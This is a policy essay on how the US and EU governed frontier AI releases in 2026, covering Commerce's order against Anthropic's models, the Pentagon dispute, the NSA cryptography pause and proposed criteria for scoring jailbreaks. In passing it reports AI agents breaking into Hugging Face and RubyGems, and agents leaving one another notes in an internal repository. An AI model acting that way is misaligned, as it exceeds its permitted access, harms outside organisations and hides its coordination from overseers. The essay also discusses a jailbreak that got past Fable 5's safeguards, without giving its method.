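On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was taking over decisions about who got early access to new models (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Under a new programme called Gold Eagle, companies would need the government's agreement before bringing partners into a launch, according to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report. Until then Anthropic had run Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak.

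A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. The official said that all cooperation was voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The denial fits the text of the executive order but is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo. Altman wrote to OpenAI employees three weeks before the CNBC report and had little reason to invent a government role, though blaming officials is a convenient way to explain a delay. Both accounts could be technically true if officials gave an opinion on each customer and OpenAI always followed it.

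Officials had earlier approved the organisations that could use Anthropic's Mythos. With GPT-5.6, their influence over access extended to a second company and to a general-purpose model that OpenAI intended for ordinary ChatGPT users.

Quartz calls Gold Eagle a clearinghouse. The executive order assigned its clearinghouse to coordinate software repairs and dealt with the choice of trusted partners separately. If Gold Eagle is the same body and CNBC's sources are right, the administration had made it a gatekeeper within about six weeks.

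### The unpublished framework

The White House presented its testing framework to companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that Google also attended and that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

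People briefed on the meetings described the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models, which outsiders can't download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access.

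Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the test more realistic because the safeguards are nearly final, but it leaves little time to act on the results. Retraining usually takes months, so reviews under this framework are more likely to change filters, access lists and launch dates than the model itself.

The limits on employees' access could matter more for safety than they first appear to. Nolan notes that earlier proposals for regulating AI often overlooked how companies use unreleased models internally. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, in an incident involving an unreleased model. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A review limited to the last month before launch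 could miss behaviour that starts earlier.

Companies seem to have agreed to the framework partly to protect their relationship with the government. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). This is consistent with Kessler's claim that other companies had learned from Anthropic's experience.

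But the companies had other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. O'Brien notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both exploring stock market listings, which a dispute with regulators could disrupt. According to Quartz, Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company.

Critics with different politics think the framework is voluntary only in name. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime", Nolan reports. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also compares the administration's steps to licensing and objects to one president having so much control over the companies.

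The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Joseph Hoefer, the lobbyist who had warned about the precedent of the June order, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Developers of open models avoid the delay of a review, but some worry, according to Nolan, that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

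### Releases from July to December

Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini reports. By then all three leading US developers had shared a new model with officials before releasing it. Anthropic had done so with Fable 5 before the order against it, so sharing a model early is weak evidence that the order changed any developer's behaviour.

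GPT-5.6's release route did not become standard. Anthropic later put Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on general sale at launch and restricted only the Mythos versions.

Officials may still have reviewed the Fable models privately before launch, since Anthropic had promised the government early access when the controls ended. Anthropic also had a strong reason to keep that promise, because Lutnick had written that Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

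Officials may also have had much more influence than the public releases suggest. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models".

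If that is right, a list of public releases is misleading because it omits models that officials rejected. Such rejections would also contradict the White House's July statement that companies alone decide when to release their models.

VandeHei doesn't name the models, and two of them may be Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Readers therefore can't tell from the account whether officials delayed the other major US releases of the autumn, which were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The government's benchmark is classified, so outsiders also can't work out from published rules which of these counted as covered models. VandeHei describes officials slowing and rejecting models, but doesn't describe any safeguard that a developer strengthened because of an NSA review.

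### The pause in cryptography research

The clearest sign of informal pressure on several companies at once is a reported request to pause research rather than a release. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

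The press reported the pause in early December, but it had apparently begun earlier. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic paused in October, and Google's work had effectively stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

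Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement on 5 December that neither announced nor denied a pause. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. In their view, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

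In the statement, Anthropic and OpenAI also argued against the NSA's approach, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also promised to move their own systems to the newer encryption by the first half of 2027.

Altman sounded more accepting a day later. He said on a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" and that the government was right to decide how such work happens and who sees it. In June, OpenAI had accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 only as a temporary measure.

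If Reuters' sources are right, three competing companies halted research for weeks in response to a request with no public legal basis. The pause doesn't clearly show that the June order made companies more obedient, because they might have agreed to the same request in May. They had brought the findings to the government themselves and had their own reasons to keep a method of breaking encryption secret.

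The companies also promised stronger safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These would be a real change in protection if they work. In the statement, the companies gave no failure rates and didn't attribute the safeguards to the NSA's request.

The pause also has drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign companies to carry on with the research that Americans can't do.

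The NSA is considering broader rules, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances could exclude many of the foreign researchers at US laboratories.

### Would staged releases have come anyway?

AI models' growing cyber abilities might have led laboratories to stage releases even without any enforcement action. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April over safety concerns, although no order restricted it. By early May, the White House was already considering an executive order on advanced models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

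OpenAI's June announcement gives this explanation some support. Sol did not cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk, but it matched Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI wrote that it was combining stronger safeguards with a phased release partly because of the model's "broader step change in capabilities". It might therefore have started with a limited group even without a request from the US government, though it would probably have chosen that group itself.

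But capability doesn't explain the whole GPT-5.6 episode. OpenAI also held back Terra, which it described as comparable to GPT-5.5, a model the public could already use. If OpenAI had only wanted to keep new hacking abilities from the public, it could have restricted Sol and released Terra immediately. Government pressure explains Terra's delay better, although a company may also prefer to launch a family of models together.

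Before the order against Anthropic, developers had released very capable models to everyone. Axios wrote in May that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities, and Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public on its first day, relying on classifiers to block dangerous requests. After the order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers, although it also had strong classifiers for the model.

The executive order makes it harder to isolate the effect of the action against Anthropic, because it came ten days before the letter to Anthropic and encouraged early access for trusted partners. Officials might have asked OpenAI to wait even if Amazon had never found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The action against Anthropic probably made OpenAI more willing to agree, but the models' growing capabilities and the executive order could have led to much of the same caution without it.

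Moonshot, a Chinese company outside US control, launched Kimi K3 in July. Quartz reports that the model came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat both on at least one benchmark. Moonshot still released it as an open model, so near-frontier ability doesn't automatically lead a developer to restrict access. But Moonshot also differs from OpenAI in its business strategy and its relations with its own government, so comparing the two can't show how much of OpenAI's restraint was due to the US government.

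## Whether the power is lawful and used for safety

When OpenAI and Google cooperated with US officials in the second half of 2026, they knew that the Commerce Department had taken a competitor's models offline with a letter. It is uncertain whether the department had the legal power to do that. Anthropic has also challenged the Pentagon's procurement ban in two courts, which reached opposite results. Officials wanted Anthropic to loosen its limits, so the dispute is also relevant to whether the government uses such powers for safety.

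### The legal theory behind the June letter

Commerce's case for the letter has four steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.
2. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, can impose such controls on one company with an "is informed" letter. As Rozenshtein explains, this spares BIS the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs.
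3. The deemed-export rule also covers technology or source code released to a foreigner inside the United States. If a company in Boston gives controlled source code to a French engineer on a work visa, it has legally exported the code to France.
4. When a foreign national uses Fable 5 over the internet, Anthropic has exported the model or released its technology.

Export lawyers knew the letters and the deemed-export rule well, but applying them to people who type prompts into a chatbot was new. Rozenshtein writes that the government had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented, since earlier letters to chip companies concerned particular buyers.

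Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, identifies the two provisions that Commerce cited and finds problems with relying on them.

The regulation on military intelligence, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers uses and users connected with a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce restricted every foreign national, so the order applied to a Canadian accountant as much as to a Russian intelligence officer. Officials could answer that Anthropic had no way to tell the two apart online. That is a practical reason for a broad order, but the regulation still doesn't cover the accountant. Commerce also didn't explain what the models would do for military intelligence.

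The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 Act and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A new frontier model fits that description much better. But Commerce would still have to show that giving people access to a model is an export, and the Harvard essay concludes that neither provision establishes this.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could defend itself by citing the export rules' exemption for software that is already widely disseminated. This could be awkward for the company to argue, because its best objection to the order is that users never received the model.

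### Does using a model release its technology?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have meant to control: the model's weights, its answers, or any use of it.

The weights are the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy of the model. Sending them abroad would be the clearest case of exporting technology. But Anthropic keeps them on its own servers, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect its foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

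Commerce could instead treat some of a model's answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include software for cyberattacks. Working exploit code might qualify, and the user clearly receives it. This is probably the best argument for the order. The Harvard essay objects that Commerce's letter named the two models but not particular answers or the controlled items they would help someone build.

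Most answers, such as a recipe or a contract summary, could not qualify anyway. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. The legal case, like the safety case, therefore depends on how well the safeguards worked, which is disputed.

The broadest theory is that any use of the model releases its technology. The Harvard essay casts doubt on this theory because a user sends a prompt and gets text back without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

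Commerce could reply that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, which means training a rival model on the original model's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the version of a program that computers run, which is translated from the source code that programmers write. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not count as a release just because someone could work hard to copy its abilities from them.

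The House also seems to have doubted that current law covers remote use. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought the bill was necessary. The vote suggests this but doesn't prove it, since legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about existing law.

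Rozenshtein, who filed a brief for Anthropic in the Pentagon case and is not a habitual defender of the administration, considers the government's authority plausible overall. But Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and the Harvard essay's objections carry more weight because they take the letter's wording into account. Commerce probably could have restricted exports of the weights, but its power to stop ordinary people from using the models is much more doubtful.

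The government had no obviously better tool. In 2025 the administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the export control list. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions law, covers a wider range of transactions, and the Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But it exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and it has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

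Commerce kept its legal theory when it eased the order. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), waived the licence requirement for approved organisations and their foreign employees, "including deemed exports and reexports". The waiver implies that the requirement would otherwise apply.

### The lawsuit of 23 June

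Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, challenged the order in court before Anthropic did, suing the federal government in Washington on 23 June. It asked a judge to vacate the order and indicated that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it needed to build and run its platform. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It also invoked the protection for informational materials, according to the Harvard essay.

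Legion's position had a weakness, because the government could have argued that Anthropic's decision had caused the loss. The letter restricted foreign nationals. Legion is American, and it lost the model only because Anthropic had cut off access for everyone.

Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left no order for the judge to vacate. Courts generally avoid deciding disputes that are already over. Legion could have argued that this one was not, because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. It is unclear how the case ended or whether any judge considered the letter's legality.

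### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

The Pentagon had long accepted the limits that later led it to exclude Anthropic. The Northern District of California found that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. During this period, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

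That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later noted that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

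Amodei refused on 26 February. Anthropic objected partly because it did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, had demanded a role in approving operations, and had become hostile in the press. He also wrote that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, based on media reports in the court record. Anthropic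 suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

Some of the Pentagon's concern is reasonable even if Anthropic acted in good faith. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will not refuse a lawful instruction during an operation. In a minor example from 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and Judge Lin found no evidence that the agency suspected malice. An early critique in Lawfare accepted that Claude raised some reliability concerns but argued that the designation went beyond the statute.

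Officials announced a much wider ban than their lawyers later defended. On 27 February Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. But the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

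### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend one designation while it heard the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during an active military conflict.

At the hearing in May, government lawyer Sharon Swingle said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a department that distrusts a supplier can simply stop buying from it (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

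On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the other designation, along with Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors. She held that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, and had not given it a chance to respond first. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin also relied on officials' conduct. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract, and by April agencies were working with Anthropic on Mythos. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

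The D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 procurement law behind it covers the risk of anyone manipulating a product to stop it from working, whatever their motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. The majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

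Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate deception because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage", but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The two rulings are legally compatible, because the D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower statute. They differ more on why the Pentagon acted.

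Neither dispute is finished. After the August decision in one, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal. In the other, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

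CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling makes contractors' position more uncertain. The ruling could also give developers that want defence contracts a reason to build fewer limits into their models. If training a model to behave in a certain way can count as manipulating it, a refusal that a developer builds into a military model might support a designation.

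Anthropic instead kept its two bans and lost the contracts, which it says has cost it billions of dollars in business. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safety measures in that agreement as "safety theater", though as a competitor he is not a neutral judge.

### Was Anthropic singled out in June?

Critics of the June order say officials did not restrict comparable models. As far as the public record shows, only Anthropic received such a letter. Commerce keeps these letters confidential, so another developer might have received one, but an order this broad would have taken that developer's model offline too. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities.

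The government's main reply came from an unnamed official, who said other models fell short of Mythos. Anthropic's comparison tests suggest that the difference did not matter for this particular bypass. Officials did seek limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but only by request.

The claim that the government acted out of hostility to Anthropic is harder to support. Just Security notes that the Pentagon's earlier designation led some people to suspect that the government was targeting the company. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But Lutnick, not Hegseth, sent the letter, and Amazon's report gave Commerce a reason unrelated to the contract dispute. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation concerns February and March, before the June order. The government also restored both models within three weeks, which fits poorly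 with a plan to punish Anthropic.

The letter did not go through interagency review, and critics have also suggested that officials bypassed the government's technical experts. But officials could have consulted experts without that review. The National Security Agency, which has many such experts, already wanted controls, and CAISI examined the safeguards before the order ended.

| Claim about the June order | What supports it |
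|---|---|
| Commerce applied a rule on military intelligence to all foreign nationals | The letter, which Bloomberg published |
| The letter skipped interagency review | Kessler's testimony to Congress |
| Hegseth saw the order as vindication | His own public statement |
| Officials had no plans to restrict comparable models | Press reports |
| Other models fell below the bar that Mythos had set | One unnamed official |
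| A China-linked group had gained access to Mythos | A single news report; Anthropic says officials never raised it |
| Officials did not consult CAISI before 12 June | No public document either way |
| Officials wanted to punish Anthropic | Inference from the Pentagon dispute |

Unequal treatment is therefore fairly well documented, but the reason for it is not. Commerce could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its evidence and saying whether it would have issued the same order for the same bypass on another company's model. Just Security recommended similar public guidance in June.

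### Why companies obey orders that may be unlawful

Anthropic obeyed Commerce's June letter in under five hours while publicly disputing its basis. In March, it had sued the Pentagon five days after receiving formal notice. Commerce wanted a safety problem fixed, which Anthropic could do without giving up much, whereas the Pentagon wanted the company to abandon two limits that Anthropic considered essential to its purpose. The Pentagon's designation was also permanent.

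Courts were also too slow to help much with the June order, which lasted 18 days. In the Pentagon case, the D.C. Circuit took four weeks to refuse Anthropic's emergency request and, even on an expedited schedule, 200 days from the first filing to decide the case. Another judge might have acted faster, but Anthropic could reasonably expect to negotiate a solution before it won a final ruling.

The penalties make it sensible for a company to comply even with an order that is probably unlawful. Suppose its lawyers see a 70% chance that a court would strike the order down. If the company ignores the order, it runs a 30% risk of having broken the law, with possible criminal charges. If it complies, it loses a few weeks' sales of one model and can keep negotiating. The penalties only deter companies that the government can punish. DeepSeek's operators had no presence in Italy, so they could refuse.

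Once the parties settle, neither has much reason to want a ruling. Anthropic had its models back, and a court might have confirmed Commerce's power to take them away again. Commerce had obtained promises of early access to future models without having to prove that it could compel that access. A court defeat would also have weakened Kessler's warning to other developers in July. Similarly, the Italian court that annulled OpenAI's fine did not rule on the emergency order.

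Hoefer warns that individual enforcement decisions can add up to something like a rule that no one has debated. Just Security notes that Commerce's confidential letters have often come before broader public restrictions. Meanwhile, companies have to guess which of their models the department could restrict and on what grounds.

The legal doubt would matter more in a longer dispute. A company that had to keep its main model offline for a year would have time to get a ruling and far more to gain from one. If the government relied on the same legal theory in that dispute, it could lose the power during an emergency.

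## What a government would need to intervene credibly

The Commerce Department's power to switch off Fable 5 by letter might not survive a court challenge. A government that wants to stop a dangerous model needs firmer legal authority, which the European Commission has had since 2 August 2026. The government also needs a predictable procedure, because companies will prepare for an order only if preparing makes one less likely.

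### Powers that already exist

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). A provider that doesn't comply can be fined. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion.

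The Act is less clear about how much evidence the Commission needs. Before it can demand safeguards against a systemic risk, it must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". A recall is harsher, but the Act requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate", as any measure must be. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

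As far as the public record shows, the Commission's AI Office has used only its milder powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents last summer in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office first decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

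Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. One likely difficulty is that a provider can restrict, withdraw or recall only a model that is on the market, and the break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model.

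The Commission also might not be able to act within days. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail. The Act makes dialogue before a recall optional, but Article 93 sets no timetable and does not provide for an interim order like the one Italy's Garante used against ChatGPT.

Three US state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) regulate large frontier developers mainly through disclosure. California's is already in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers' core duties are to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois adds independent audits from 2028. None of these duties gives an official the power to halt a deployment. A state that wanted to stop one quickly would probably have to ask a judge,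 as Florida has done.

### Florida's request against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint also includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance.

The two sides then spent much of the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court because the complaint refers to a federal law on children's privacy, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September.

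On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Besides the limit on developing new models, the state wants minors in Florida kept off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The state also wants OpenAI to stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

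The motion cites attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and on RubyGems, a service for sharing code. It also relies on the company's own calls for regulation: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request.

There is no known ruling on Florida's motion. Digital Policy Alert (2026) still listed it as under deliberation in mid-November, seven weeks after the state filed it. The Dutch court took 35 days to bar Grok's undressing feature.

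*Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) presents the case as a test of how far states can restrict AI companies while the federal government declines to. The limit on new models is probably the hardest part for Florida to win. The lawsuit is largely about misleading consumers and collecting children's data, and a judge could address both by ordering changes to ChatGPT's marketing and sign-up process. Agents that break into other companies' systems are a serious danger, but separate from those harms. To prevent it, a Florida county court would have to supervise research that takes place mostly in other states.

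### How much evidence should justify an order

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique unlocks.
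- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and how few attempts it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

Neither Anthropic nor the government has published scores for the technique in Amazon's report, so the ratings below are inferences from what each side said about it.

| Criterion | Anthropic's account | Officials' account | Evidence that would settle it |
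|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low; weaker models could do the same | High; it opened the way to Mythos's hacking abilities | The same attack tasks, given to Fable 5 and its rivals |
| Breadth | Low; it unlocked one borderline behaviour | Probably high; it got past the main barrier | Attempts to use it for other attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | Unclear | Unclear | The number of attempts and the skill needed |
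| Discoverability | Unclear | Unclear | Whether outsiders find it without help |

The public argument was almost entirely about the first two criteria. The best clue about the other two is Katie Moussouris's point that the prompts were ordinary defensive requests. If she is right, other people could easily find the technique.

Anthropic has not explained how to combine the scores, and simply adding them could mislead. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3. A famous jailbreak that works on the first try for many tasks, but gives an attacker nothing beyond what a free tool offers, would score 0 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other criteria. Its total of 9 out of 12 would make it look severe, even though it would do almost no harm. A better rule would require a minimum score for capability gain. For example, officials could issue an emergency order only if that score reached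 2, and the other three scores would determine how fast they had to act.

Under such a rule, the officials' account of the Amazon report would justify an order, but Anthropic's would not. Resolving the dispute would then depend on a comparison that CAISI could probably run in a few days.

The gate favours developers in one respect, because it measures danger relative to what other models already allow. When a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the measured gain from every other jailbreak shrinks, even though the world has become more dangerous. A government could correct for this by adding an absolute limit for a few kinds of attack, such as those on power grids.

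Another gap is that the score measures what a technique has already done, while officials feared what it might lead to. Before deciding whether to intervene, officials could ask testers to spend a fixed time trying to extend the technique to plainly harmful tasks. They should not wait until a jailbreak reaches Anthropic's most severe class, because Anthropic's example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks.

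The criteria also apply only to cyberattacks. For a product like Grok, a maximum failure rate on a fixed set of abusive requests would be more useful.

### Remedies between a request and a shutdown

In June the US government asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and within a day it restricted both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It didn't try an intermediate measure until two weeks later, when it let approved organisations use Mythos 5.

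The AI Act has more steps. The Commission can demand documents, then evaluate the model with access that may include its source code, and then require changes or a recall. This suits a slow investigation. In an emergency, the steps would have to be ones that a company can take in hours:

1. Tighten the existing filters and accept more false alarms.
2. Switch off the risky feature, or limit it to verified users.
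3. Suspend the model.

For Fable 5, the first step could have meant blocking nearly all cybersecurity requests for two weeks, as Anthropic already did with biology. Programmers would have lost some help, but everyone else could have kept using the model. For Grok, the second step would have meant switching off edits to photos of real people and leaving the rest of the chatbot running.

Steps short of suspension would not always be enough. If the officials were right that the jailbreak had broken Fable 5's main barrier, tighter filters might have failed too. A government should therefore be able to go straight to suspension when the evidence is strong. Each smaller step also needs a deadline so that a company can't use it to stall.

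Smaller remedies also make a regulator's threats more believable. When OpenAI's information campaign in Italy fell short, a daily fine like those in Brazil and the Netherlands would have given the Garante a penalty it could realistically impose.

### Published conditions for lifting an order

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a useful comparison. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. In August 2020 it published proposed requirements for public comment, and in November it issued the final ones. The flight-control software had to compare two sensors instead of relying on one. Airlines had to reroute some wiring, train their pilots and test-fly each stored aircraft before it carried passengers again.

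The conditions were specific enough for airlines, pilots' unions and foreign regulators to check. The closest equivalent in AI is the Garante's list of nine conditions for ChatGPT, which it issued 12 days after its order. The Commerce Department published no such list for Fable 5.

A government could not copy the FAA's method exactly, because the 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months and a frontier model may be obsolete within that time. Publishing the details of a jailbreak would also help attackers. But officials can publish what they will measure and the result they require, while keeping the test prompts secret. For example, they could require that a model refuse at least 99% of a hidden set of requests for exploit code, including requests that use jailbreaks the developer has not seen.

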